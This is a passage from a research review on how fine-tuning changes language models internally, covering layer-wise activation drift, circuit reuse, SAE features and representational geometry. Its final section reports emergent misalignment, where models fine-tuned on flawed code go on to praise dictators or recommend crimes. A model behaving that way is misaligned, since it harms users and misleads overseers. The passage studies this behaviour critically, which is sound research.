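| How far its activations moved | Compare the outputs using CKA or cosine similarity | Changes in earlier layers carry forward |
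| What breaks without it | Zero the layer, or swap in another model's copy | Later layers receive inputs unlike those in training |

Activation change is especially easy to misread because the residual stream carries every earlier change into later layers. Suppose fine-tuning changes what each layer adds to the stream by a vector of length $\delta$, and these vectors point in unrelated directions. After $\ell$ layers the total change is about $\delta\sqrt{\ell}$, which is $4\delta$ after 16 layers and $8\delta$ after 64. The last layer's activations change the most, even though every layer's own contribution changed by the same amount.

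### Lower layers settle first

Raghu and colleagues made an early claim about the order in which layers develop. They applied SVCCA to a convolutional and a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that layers near the input generally reached their final representations first, although the very top layers were an exception. They therefore proposed Freeze Training, which stops updating layers one after another, starting with those nearest the input. This saved computation and also seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

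The SVCCA comparison is biased towards finding that lower layers settle first. Even if every layer's weights settled at the same step, small remaining changes would add up with depth, so the higher layers would seem to settle later. Freeze Training is better evidence because it is an intervention. It shows that these networks could do well without further changes to their lower layers, but not that those layers would have stopped changing by themselves.

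### Layer roles on artificial grammars

Two studies have tracked what role each layer plays as small transformers train. Both used versions of the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial grammar that generates a sequence by repeatedly replacing each hidden symbol with two or more symbols on the level below. Because researchers know the whole tree of symbols behind each sequence, they can check whether a layer reflects it.

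Liu (2025), in *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, scored each layer by how much its attention varied with the tokens' places in the tree. One set of models was causal, so each position could attend only to earlier tokens. The other was masked, so the models could use context from both sides. The average score developed in three phases:

- From step 0 to 5,000, it rose from about 0.1 to between 0.5 and 0.6, as the models memorised training sequences.
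- From step 5,000 to 15,000, it stayed roughly level while they learned to handle new sequences of the same kind.
- From step 15,000 to 35,000, they began to generalise to less familiar sequences. The causal models' score slipped from about 0.6 to 0.5, and the masked models' score held steady.

On sequences with different statistics from the training data, the most specialised layer was the first of six in the causal models and the last in the masked ones. Both scored 0.51. Liu attributes this difference to the direction of attention. However, the masked models also had to classify the symbol at the root of the tree, which could have encouraged specialisation in the last layer. The causal result also depended on the test, since the second layer scored 0.49 and the first only 0.24 on new combinations of familiar rules.

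The three phases track the average across all layers, so they don't show when any one layer acquired its role. Liu suggests that the causal models' late decline reflects work becoming concentrated in the first layer, but the averaged curve can't confirm this. Most runs lasted 200,000 steps, so the arrangement at step 35,000 may not have been final. Liu acknowledges that the link between specialisation and generalisation is only a correlation.

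In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) measured individual layers at four checkpoints. The models had to predict the last token of a sentence. In this grammar a hidden symbol can expand into two or three symbols, so the sentence may end in a unit of two or three tokens.

This ambiguity makes it possible to calculate what the model should achieve at each stage. With $v = 8$ symbols on each level and a fraction $f = 1/4$ of all possible pairs and triples allowed, a model that knows the last three tokens form a unit has about $vf = 2$ candidates for the final token, and a loss of

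$$\ln(vf) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

A model that can't tell a triple from a pair has a loss of about

$$\ln(vf) + (1-f)\ln 2 \approx 1.21.$$

The loss of Parley's models first levelled off near the higher value. It fell to the lower value after the models began to represent the group of tokens just before the last three, which helps determine where the final unit starts. The loss fell further as the models represented deeper levels of the tree.

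How the layers divided the work changed at the same time. At the early checkpoints, a probe trained to predict the last token did about as well after the first few layers as at the end of the network. Later in training, the deepest hidden symbol became readable around the middle of the network, and the second half gradually improved the prediction. Parley calls this an encoder–decoder structure, because the first half builds a description of the sentence and the second half turns it into a prediction. The boundary was near the middle in both 6-layer and 12-layer models, so it did not fall after a fixed number of layers.

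These read-out results also give some evidence about which layers the model needs. Training a new output layer on layer 3 is equivalent to removing the layers above it, so the early result shows that the model did not need the upper layers for that prediction. The effect of the training data is less certain. When every sentence had the same tree shape, each layer of a three-layer model instead handled one more level of the grammar. But this comparison changes both the data and the model's depth, and three-layer models never reached the best possible loss on the variable trees.

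### Supervised fine-tuning, layer by layer

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) collected all four kinds of evidence about fine-tuning. They compared the base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 at 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B, and of Mistral-7B. They chose these families because both include a version trained with SFT but without later preference training.

The activations changed mainly near the output. In the 32B model, CKA between the base and SFT versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The distance between the two versions' average activations was below 1 in most layers but rose above 12 within the last five. It rose partly because activations in the last fifth of the network are much larger in both versions. Activations there also occupy fewer directions in both versions, so the late layers already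 differed from earlier layers before fine-tuning.

For the read-out test, Zhao and colleagues predicted the next token directly from each layer's output. In the 32B model, accuracy on MMLU was below 0.05 for the first 50 layers, rose above 0.60 within the last 14, then fell to 0.52 at the very end. They describe this as a "sharp phase transition", but the change occurs across layers, not over training time. They also link it to task adaptation. The result alone doesn't establish that link, because any language model, fine-tuned or not, has to produce a token prediction by its last layer.

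The weight-change measurements come from models fine-tuned on a separate dataset. In the 13B model, the attention matrices in the early layers changed by about 0.05, and the change grew from the middle of the network onward, reaching just over 0.10 in the last layer. The measurements exclude the MLPs. This twofold difference is much smaller than the differences in activations, as one would expect if small changes accumulate through the layers.

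The swapping experiment replaced blocks of layers in the base model with the same layers from the SFT model, and vice versa. In the 13B base model, swapping in the first fifth of the SFT layers lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.001 and swapping in the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, while a swap in the middle raised it by 0.003. Zhao and colleagues concede that these effects are small but say the pattern recurs across datasets and models. All three changes are smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.004 for an accuracy of 0.6 even on all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions. Comparing the models' answers question by question could detect smaller differences, but I would not base a theory of layer roles on these figures.

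The results were clearer when they trained only parts of each model. They divided each model into five blocks and applied LoRA to some of them, keeping the number of trainable weights roughly constant. The scores below are accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Trained blocks, counting from the input | Accuracy | LoRA on all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Fifth | 0.135 | 0.19 |
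| 7B | Second | 0.375 | 0.28 |
| 13B | First | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 13B | Second to fourth | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 32B | First | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 32B | Second and third | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Middle blocks did best in each of the three larger models, but the best choice varied, and selecting it after seeing the scores makes the method look better than it is. The paper calls the 7B model's best block "upper-middle", although its notation makes that block the second from the input. A finer division of the 13B model, into ten blocks, supports the advantage of middle blocks. On ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic text, training the fifth block gave an accuracy of 0.477, compared with 0.382 for the last.

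When all the layers were trained, the late ones changed most, yet training only the late ones worked badly. These findings are compatible because the weight measurements show where unrestricted training makes its largest changes, while the LoRA experiment shows where training is most useful. A change in a middle layer can affect every layer above it, but a change in the last block can't alter what the earlier layers compute.

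Zhao and colleagues go further, proposing that the middle layers absorb new knowledge while the top layers overwrite old knowledge. To support the claim that training the middle blocks preserves what the model knew, they measured the 13B model's perplexity (how badly it predicts text) on IFEval, a set of instructions. Perplexity was 14.53 before training, 14.54 after training the middle blocks and 14.70 after training all layers. These differences are small, and a model that had learned nothing would also have stayed at 14.53. The study compares only the start and end of fine-tuning, so we can't tell from it whether the middle or the top changed first.

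### Layers that stay critical

Removing a layer can have a far larger effect than swapping it. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set all the attention and MLP weights in one layer to zero, so the residual stream passed through unchanged. They repeated this for each layer of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the base version of each and three descendants that other developers had made through instruction tuning, distillation from a stronger model or RL.

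Removing a critical layer reduced accuracy on mathematics problems by 60% to 80%. The critical layers were layer 23 in the Qwen models and layers 15 and 18 in the Llama models. These layers were largely the same in all four versions. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest drops were only 10% to 30% and no single layer stood out.

Removing a layer tests whether the model depends on it, while swapping tests whether the model depends on the changes fine-tuning made to that layer. Layer 23 could be essential to both the base and fine-tuned models yet interchangeable between them. This difference between the tests may explain why Nepal and colleagues found much larger effects than Zhao and colleagues.

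Their results suggest that post-training mostly preserves the importance of these layers, but a layer can remain essential while its computation changes. They tested base models but no checkpoints from earlier in pretraining, so the results show that these layers were critical by the end of pretraining but not when they became critical.

### Late layers in BERT and in robot models

The idea that fine-tuning mainly changes late layers goes back to work on BERT, a masked language model that Google released in 2018. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) trained a 12-layer version on three tasks. Training on MultiNLI or on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, mostly changed activations in the top layers. Training the model to parse sentences changed activations from about layer 5 onward, so the affected layers depended on the task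 in the same network.

The top layers could change a lot without losing much linguistic information. Merchant and colleagues trained probes for eight properties, such as parts of speech and the relations between words. After fine-tuning, no probe's score fell by more than 2.9 points, and the model fine-tuned on parsing gained 4.35 points on one property. Probes on a BERT with random weights scored 6 to 41 points lower than probes on the pretrained model. Fine-tuning also changed activations less on sentences unlike the training data, so the measured drift depends partly on the test sentences.

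Results are less uniform across other models and tasks. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) found that MultiNLI training changed mainly the top layers of BERT and a similar model, ELECTRA, but changed XLNet drastically. In *SliceFine* (2025), drift in the upper layers grew with the rank of the update on two tasks but stayed small on two others, even at higher ranks.

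In vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions, fine-tuning mostly changes the layers near the output. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) compared OpenVLA with OpenVLA-OFT, a variant that outputs continuous movements instead of discrete action tokens. Both had trained on the same simulated tasks. The cosine similarity between their average activations was above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15, fell from 0.997 to 0.980 over layers 16 to 28, and was between 0.917 and 0.938 in the last layer. Grant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reshapes the final third of the network.

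But both models were already fine-tuned, so the comparison shows how two kinds of fine-tuning differ, not how far either model moved from its pretrained state. Grant and colleagues also compared four OFT models trained on different sets of tasks. The last layers of these models were much more alike, with similarities of 0.973 to 0.992. So the form of the output seems to have mattered more than the task, although OFT's training recipe also differs from OpenVLA's in other ways.

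### Late in training, not late in the network

"Late specialisation" can also refer to training time, as it does in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Onda, Bailey and Farrell, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned models that match images with text and tested them at several checkpoints. In one model, trained on bird photographs, the ability to match unfamiliar species to descriptions without names peaked around epoch 20. The ability to match familiar birds to their names peaked at epoch 60, by which time the first ability had declined.

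In a larger comparison, Onda and colleagues chose each run's final checkpoint by its score on matching images to class names. On datasets whose classes differed from those in the training data, the models' ability to use descriptions had peaked before that checkpoint in 65 of 72 cases (24 runs, each tested on three datasets). The researchers trained each combination of model and method only once, so they don't know how much the timing would vary between random seeds. Larger weight movement after the peak correlated with a larger decline in this ability (a correlation of 0.50), which they treat as descriptive, not causal.

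The results average weight movement over whole networks, so they don't show which layers specialised. In one closely examined run, the model became worse at matching images to descriptions, but its image representations still separated the classes well, so it had kept much of the visual information. A late layer in a language model could similarly keep its information but change how it passes that information on.

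### A new role or a new output format

Suppose fine-tuning changes layer 30 of a 32-layer model far more than layer 15. Layer 30 may have begun to compute something the model could not compute before. It may also be converting an answer from earlier layers into a new format, such as motor commands instead of words.

A low CKA score is compatible with either explanation. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), ordinary robot training reduced CKA on text tokens to 0.34 at layer 24, and the model became much worse at answering questions about images. The paper presents this as evidence that training damaged the representations and not only the behaviour. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), which compares driving models with the vision-language models they came from, likewise says that distant layers "genuinely encode different information".

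Uneven scaling is a counterexample. Take a centred representation with nine uncorrelated columns of equal variance, and multiply one column by 100. CKA between the old and new versions is

$$\frac{100^2 + 8}{\sqrt{9}\,\sqrt{100^4 + 8}} \approx 0.33,$$

yet dividing that column by 100 recovers the original exactly. A new output format that greatly amplified one direction could therefore produce a score as low as the robot model's without removing any information.

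Comparing a fixed probe with a refitted one helps identify such cases. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) did this for the semantic classes of words in BERT. The fixed probes did much worse on the top layers of fine-tuned versions. After fine-tuning on a paraphrase task, however, refitted probes did slightly better than the original probes had on pretrained BERT, so the top layers had kept the information but encoded it differently.

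To test whether the late layers have taken on a new role, a researcher can train new probes on their input and output. If the correct answer is already readable from the input, the late layers are probably only formatting it. If it becomes readable only in the output, and only in the fine-tuned model, they are probably computing it. But probes can't show whether the model uses that answer, so the decisive test is to swap the late layers between the original and fine-tuned models and score the answers in a way that ignores their format.

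Imagine that fine-tuning raises accuracy from 40% to 60%. The two explanations then predict different results for the hybrid models:

| Early layers | Late layers | If the late layers changed only the format | If the late layers gained the new ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 40% | 40% |
| Fine-tuned | Base | 60% | 40% |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 40% | 60% |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 60% | 60% |

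If both hybrids stay at 40%, the ability may depend on changes in both halves, or the halves may no longer be compatible. A linear map between them, fitted on unrelated text, could correct for a change of coordinates without teaching the model the task. Removing the late layers would not distinguish these explanations, because accuracy would collapse either way. Zhao and colleagues' swaps are the closest existing test, but with a change of only 0.003, there is almost no improvement to attribute to either half.

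Repeating the swap at every checkpoint would also show when the new role appears. The researcher would attach each checkpoint's late layers to the base model's early layers and look for the first step at which the hybrid reliably beats the base model. The late layers might change the format of the answers at step 50 but start to improve their accuracy only at step 800, and a curve of activation change alone could easily suggest step 50 for both.

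## Whether fine-tuning builds new mechanisms or strengthens old ones

Swapping layers between models can show where a new ability is located, but not how much of it the pretrained model already had. Fine-tuning can improve performance through three kinds of internal change.

| Outcome | What changes | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | Existing components do the same job more reliably | The pretrained model's circuit still accounts for the fine-tuned model's answers, and its parts have kept their functions |
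| Rewiring | Existing components pass information along different routes | The circuit has mostly the same heads and MLPs, but different connections between them matter |
| New formation | A feature or circuit appears that the pretrained model lacked | Thorough searches of the pretrained model don't find it, and removing it from the fine-tuned model removes the improvement |

A single fine-tuning run can produce all three. Distinguishing them helps date a circuit, because one that fine-tuning only strengthens first appeared during pretraining. The hardest to establish is that a circuit is new, since a search of the pretrained model may have been too weak to find it.

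### An entity-tracking circuit that survives fine-tuning

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B, an early Meta model, keeps track of objects. Each prompt lists the contents of seven labelled boxes (e.g. "The apple is in Box F") and ends with "Box F contains the". Guessing at random among the seven objects gives an accuracy of 0.14. They compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned descendants. Two of these had trained on arithmetic, which has no obvious connection with tracking objects, yet both did much better at the task than Llama-7B.

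To find the circuit in Llama-7B, they replaced the signal along one path between two components with the signal from a random prompt and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Working backwards from the output, they collected 90 heads, then dropped those that contributed little, leaving 72. They tested the same 72 heads in every model, replacing every other head's output with its average and leaving the MLPs intact.

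| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the whole model's. Random sets of heads of the same size scored almost zero, so the original circuit clearly survived fine-tuning. But more than half of the improvement depended on other heads, even though the circuit's faithfulness was 0.88. The arithmetic models gained 16 points over Llama-7B, while the circuit's 72 heads gained only 6 or 7. When Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in the arithmetic models, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original ones.

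They still call this enhancement because the additional heads did the same jobs as the old ones. They identified these jobs by patching activations from one prompt into another. Suppose one prompt contains a question about the first box in its list, and another, with different objects and labels, contains a question about the third. If patching a head's output from the second prompt into the first makes the model output the third object in the first prompt's list, the head must carry a position and not a label or an object. Some heads computed the position of the correct object, others passed that position to the last token, and a final group, the "value fetchers", used the position to look up the object. These groups did the same jobs in all four models.

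Next, they used cross-model activation patching (CMAP) to find which step had improved. Ordinary activation patching moves activations between prompts within one model, while CMAP moves them between models on the same prompt:

1. Run the fine-tuned model and save the outputs of the chosen heads.
2. Run the original model on the same prompt, but overwrite the outputs of the same heads with the saved ones.
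3. Let the rest of the original model finish the computation, and score its answer.

Patching the value fetchers raised Llama-7B's performance to the level of the arithmetic models, and patching the heads that pass on the position also produced a substantial gain. The patching could not have worked if fine-tuning had changed the coordinates in which these heads write, so the correspondence problem was evidently mild here.

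CMAP can show that an improvement passes through a component, but not whether it began there. A value fetcher's output depends on the fine-tuned model's earlier computations, so patching that output also brings in the effects of earlier changes. The value fetchers could therefore have carried the whole improvement even if fine-tuning had left their own weights unchanged. Prakash and colleagues also compared only finished models and did not study when the enhancement occurs during fine-tuning, which they left to future work.

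### Arithmetic circuits that change their connections

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tracked circuits during fine-tuning and found that training rewired them. They trained Pythia-1.4B with LoRA on five kinds of mathematical problem and extracted a circuit at the start and at ten later checkpoints. Before fine-tuning, the model's accuracy was 46.9% on sums with numbers up to 100 and 9.9% on sums with numbers up to 500. LoRA at rank 32 raised these scores to 97.4% and 69.7%.

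Their circuits consist of nodes (heads and MLPs) and edges (connections from one node's output to another's input). They used gradients to estimate how much the model's output would change if the signal along each edge came from an altered problem, such as one with a minus sign in place of a plus. They kept the 5% of edges with the largest estimates. The circuits' faithfulness was above 80% both before and during fine-tuning on every task except addition and subtraction, where it started at 77.5%.

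Faithfulness here measures how well the circuit reproduces the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If the model gets most sums wrong, a faithful circuit also gets most of them wrong, so the comparison is not simply between a weak adding mechanism and a strong one, as it would be if the model could already add.

They counted the nodes and edges that changed between one checkpoint and the next, divided each count by the number in the initial circuit, and averaged the results over the run. In the three tasks they examined most closely, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. The number of changes fell from checkpoint to checkpoint as accuracy rose. For sums up to 100, their settings imply a run of about 250 updates (4,000 training examples, 32 per update, two passes through the data), so the circuit reorganised and began to settle within a few hundred steps.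 They saw the same general pattern when they trained all the weights and when they used larger models from two other families.

The higher rate of change for edges than for nodes is weaker evidence of rewiring than it seems. A node stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does, so if nine of a head's ten edges are replaced, the head still counts as unchanged. Random errors in the edge estimates would produce the same pattern. A researcher could measure the change caused by these errors by extracting the circuit several times from one checkpoint, using slightly different problems each time. Wang and colleagues ran a similar robustness test and found that the circuits of pretrained and fine-tuned models stayed more consistent than those of a network with random weights. However, they did not subtract the change caused by such errors from their rates of change.

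An intervention gives better evidence that the changed edges matter. In a new fine-tuning run, the five layers where the most edges had changed were given a higher LoRA rank. Accuracy at predicting the next term in a sequence was 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when five random layers had the higher rank and 83.4% for ordinary LoRA with slightly more trainable weights. On multiplication and division, the gain over random layers was only half a point. In the sequence experiment, the selected layers also had twice the learning rate of ordinary LoRA, which could account for part of the gain. Because the method needs a circuit from after fine-tuning, it can't be used to predict where the changes will happen.

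### How both results can hold

Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the tasks. Before fine-tuning, Llama-7B could already track objects fairly well, so it had a working circuit to strengthen, whereas Pythia-1.4B got most of the mathematical problems wrong. The training data also differed. The arithmetic models in the entity-tracking study never trained on boxes, so the loss did not directly reward changes to the tracking circuit, while Pythia trained on the kinds of problem used to test it.

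The two studies conflict less if one compares their units of analysis. Both found that most of the original components remained in use. Prakash and colleagues fixed a set of heads and tested whether it still worked, so their faithfulness test would not have detected changes in the connections between those heads. A direct test would apply one method to one model on tasks that differ mainly in starting accuracy. If the model's initial ability determines the outcome, edges should change more on tasks where it starts out less accurate.

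Neither study shows a circuit forming from nothing. Wang and colleagues describe the fine-tuned circuits as new, but another of their experiments suggests a good deal of reuse. Pythia-1.4B initially solved only 0.9% of two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. Of the 100 most important edges in the circuit for these problems, 69 were also among the top 100 in a merger of the circuits for the two separate steps. For comparison, the two single-step circuits shared 51 of their top 100 edges.

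### What an old dictionary can say about new features

A circuit may keep the same components while the features they write change. Chopra used frozen SAEs to measure how far the original latents of Gemma 3 1B IT shifted, across four tasks and three layers. The table gives the cosine similarity between the latents after 2,000 training examples and those of the starting model. The last column gives the share of layer 22's total fall in similarity that had happened by the first measurement, at 400 examples.

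| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 | Share of fall by 400 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (inference) | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 | 59% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 | 71% |
| WildJailbreak (refusing harmful requests) | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 | 81% |

The fourth task, calling software tools, had only 50 training examples, but similarity at layer 22 still fell to 0.873. In every run long enough to show when drift occurred, most of the measured drift came early. Without a random-noise baseline, the size of the drift is hard to interpret, but the comparison between early and late training is less affected.

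Chopra also tried to identify what had changed. He found the main directions in which the activations had moved, shifted the original activations along each one, and recorded which latents switched on or off. A language model then sorted these latents into seven categories based on their published descriptions. In layer 22, latents for computer code made up 40% of the classified latents for MultiNLI and 25% for GSM8K, although neither task involves programming. He concludes that fine-tuning disturbs features unrelated to its objective.

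These percentages represent four latents out of ten and five out of twenty. The small numbers also undermine his claim that safety training is unusual in changing early layers more than late ones. He counted 30 disrupted latents in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But his method selects the ten most affected latents for each direction with an unusually large effect, and it found three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. The counts therefore reflect the number of directions, not how much each layer changed. According to the similarity scores in the table, safety training, like the other tasks, changed layer 22 far more than layer 7.

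A more basic problem with naming new features this way is that a frozen dictionary has no latents for them. Suppose training on MultiNLI creates a feature for "the answer must be one of three fixed labels". If its direction overlaps with old latents for code and lists, those latents will switch on, and the analysis will record a change in code features. How latents are classified also depends on the dictionary's size. For tool calling, 42.5% of the affected latents in layer 22 counted as irrelevant trivia with a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, compared with 12% with one of about 262,000.

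### Spatial features in a model trained on images

A retrained dictionary can represent features that the original model lacked. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-More, which combines an image encoder with Llama 3.1 8B. They took public SAEs for the language model and continued training them on LLaVA-More's activations on 50,000 image-question pairs. Each latent kept its place in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its direction had turned.

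They counted a latent as adapted if it responded to images and was among the 25% whose directions had turned most. About 5% met both conditions. The second condition is relative, so a quarter of the latents would meet it however little the dictionary had changed. To find spatial features, they looked for adapted latents that fired more often on questions with words such as "left" and "behind". They then replaced the questions with neutral requests to describe the image and discarded latents that stopped firing, because these might have responded only to the words.

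Deleting the direction of a layer 7 spatial feature associated with "above" at the text tokens reduced accuracy on questions about that relation by 15.5 points, and on general questions about images by 0.1. Deleting random features from the same layer reduced it by 0.9 points. For the six features with the largest effects, deletion reduced accuracy on their own relations by 8 to 15.5 points. These figures probably overestimate a typical feature's effect, because they are the largest drops in the set and each feature was tested on questions that strongly activated it.

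The deletions are good evidence that the fine-tuned model uses these directions, but they don't show that image training created them. Llama 3.1 could already read and write about objects being above or beside one another. Naghashyar and colleagues describe features that "emerge or reorient", and a large turn in a latent's direction could mean either that an old feature moved or that retraining reused a spare latent for a new one. Checking whether the latent still fires on the same text as before would help distinguish the two. Retraining also changed both the model and the data, whereas the staged method of Bricken and colleagues varies them separately. Because the comparison covers only the states before and after fine-tuning, it can't show when during fine-tuning any feature emerged or changed.

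### New cities beside an existing map

Researchers can more easily tell whether fine-tuning extends an old representation when they know exactly what that representation should contain. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small transformers on questions about 5,075 real cities, identifying each city by an arbitrary code rather than its coordinates. The questions covered seven tasks, including giving the distance between two cities, calculating an angle between three and deciding whether two lines between cities cross. A model trained on all seven tasks developed an internal map of the cities, which was visible in the directions along which its activations varied most.

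In a model trained from scratch on angles, a probe could start to recover coordinates slightly before the model's answers improved. The representation of those coordinates was largely fixed after about 15% of training, while the accuracy of the answers that depend on it continued to rise.

Park then placed 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the seven-task model on questions about them. If the model extended its map, learning about the new cities through one task should have let it use them in the others. This happened to a considerable extent when the model was trained on angles, but when it was trained on distances, it could use the new cities only in distance questions.

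Adding distance questions to another task even made things worse. Let $\text{Imp}_i(D_j)$ be the improvement on task $i$ after fine-tuning on data from task $j$. If two datasets simply combine their benefits, one would expect

$$\text{Imp}_i(D_j \cup D_k) = \max\big(\text{Imp}_i(D_j),\, \text{Imp}_i(D_k)\big).$$

Pairs that included distance often fell short of this, but other pairs did not. A probe fitted on 4,000 of the original cities explains the poor transfer of the new knowledge. Its errors on the new cities were nearly ten times as large after training that included distance as after training without it. A model that had the new cities from the start of pretraining placed them as accurately as any other city, so their position in the ocean was not the cause.

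The distance-trained model already had a map that served all seven tasks, but fine-tuning stored the new cities outside it. Fine-tuning therefore may not use an existing structure, even one that could do the job. Tasks whose representations differed from the others when trained alone tended to transfer less well, but Park calls the findings correlational and leaves the mechanism open. Distance was the only task he classed as divergent, so something else about distance questions could explain the result.

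### Facts that become available one task at a time

A similar separation may exist for ordinary facts. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) asked whether a model that learns a fact for one kind of question can also use it for others. They tested 230 facts, such as the capital of France, in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true.

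Let $E(f,t)$ be the first checkpoint at which a model reliably retrieves fact $f$ in task $t$. Let $E(f,\bar t)$ be the first at which it retrieves the fact in any other task, and $E(\cdot,t)$ the first at which it can do task $t$ for at least a quarter of the facts. If all tasks draw on one shared store, then

$$E(f,t) \leq \max\big(E(f,\bar t),\, E(\cdot,t)\big).$$

For example, if a model can complete "The capital of France is" by checkpoint 20 and becomes competent at multiple choice by checkpoint 30, it should be able to pick Paris from a list by then. In the 7B version of Olmo 3, this prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and task that could test it. In the 32B version of Olmo 3.1, it failed for 50.3%.

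Some failures could come from the threshold for reliable retrieval, a score of 0.6. A fact that scores 0.62 in one task and 0.58 in another counts as a failure although the difference is trivial. Changing the threshold to 0.4 or 0.8 left the rate near 50% in the smaller model, but a threshold of 0.8 reduced it to 33.5% in the larger one. Elhelo and colleagues also tested the 7B model without a threshold, by checking whether the log-probability of a correct answer is the sum of one term for the fact and one for the task. It was not, and the mismatch between particular facts and tasks accounted for 23% of the variance in the final model.

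In OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models, they also searched for small sets of neurons and attention heads that mattered for one fact in one task. For facts about official languages, disabling these components in OLMo 2 7B reduced accuracy on the targeted fact in the targeted task by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, fell by at most 8%. Because the search explicitly rewarded this separation, the result shows that separable sets exist but doesn't rule out that the model also has shared storage.

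Only three of the 7B model's 105 checkpoints came from post-training, so the results are mainly about pretraining. They still affect how to interpret fine-tuning, which may only make a fact the model had already learned available to another task. Before claiming that fine-tuning added a fact, a researcher would need to test the starting model for it in several formats.

### Expansion under SFT and contraction under RL

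The geometry of a whole layer changes in opposite directions under different fine-tuning objectives. Li and colleagues first used RankMe, the effective number of directions in use, to divide the pretraining of OLMo 2 and Pythia models into three phases:

- In a short warmup phase, the representation collapses onto a few directions, and the model produces repetitive text.
- In an expansion phase, RankMe rises two- to threefold. The Pythia models' predictions come to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data most closely near the end of this phase.
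- In a compression phase, variance becomes concentrated in the leading directions again. Most of the Pythia models' improvement on TriviaQA happens here.

A simple linear model trained by gradient descent went through the same three phases, but only when some output classes were much more common than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were classes. Language models meet both conditions. When the linear model lacked either one, the compression phase disappeared.

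In Tülu 3.1 8B, RankMe rose during SFT and DPO and fell during RLVR. These changes don't establish that new features formed during SFT and DPO or that old ones strengthened during RLVR. If ten directions have equal variance, RankMe is 10. If fine-tuning doubles the activations along one of them, that direction's variance quadruples and RankMe falls to about 8.5, although all ten directions remain. RankMe can also rise because existing weak directions become stronger, without any new ones forming.

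Behaviour gives a little more evidence about RLVR. Li and colleagues let the model attempt problems from a mathematics competition many times, and counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeded. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model solved more problems than its DPO starting point with 16 attempts, but fewer with 256. For example, if the starting model solves each of two problems with probability 0.02 per attempt, it will solve on average 28% of them with 16 attempts and 99% with 256. If RL raises the probability to 0.5 on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, both figures become 50%. The model has then become more reliable on a problem it could already sometimes solve, and can no longer solve the other.

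This pattern fits the strengthening of old mechanisms better than the formation of new ones, at least for these problems. A model that had learned a generally better method should not do worse when given more attempts. Li and colleagues link the loss of variety to the fall in RankMe, but describe their findings as primarily correlational. The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the starting checkpoint. When they fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining on the same SFT data, later checkpoints fitted that data better but did not improve on a different set of instructions.

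## Sudden change during fine-tuning: the case of emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws, and the models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when answering unrelated questions. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, so the flawed code alone can't explain it. Several groups have since tried to determine when during fine-tuning emergent misalignment begins, some from the model's internals and some from its answers. No such estimates are available to compare for most other changes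 during fine-tuning.

Most of these studies use Betley and colleagues' scoring method, in which a second language model, the judge, rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and again for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight questions they had selected, but 6% on 48 they had preregistered. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports earlier findings that the rate also shifts substantially when researchers rescore the same answers with a different judge or cutoff. Any estimate of when misalignment emerges during fine-tuning will also shift if it is based on this rate.

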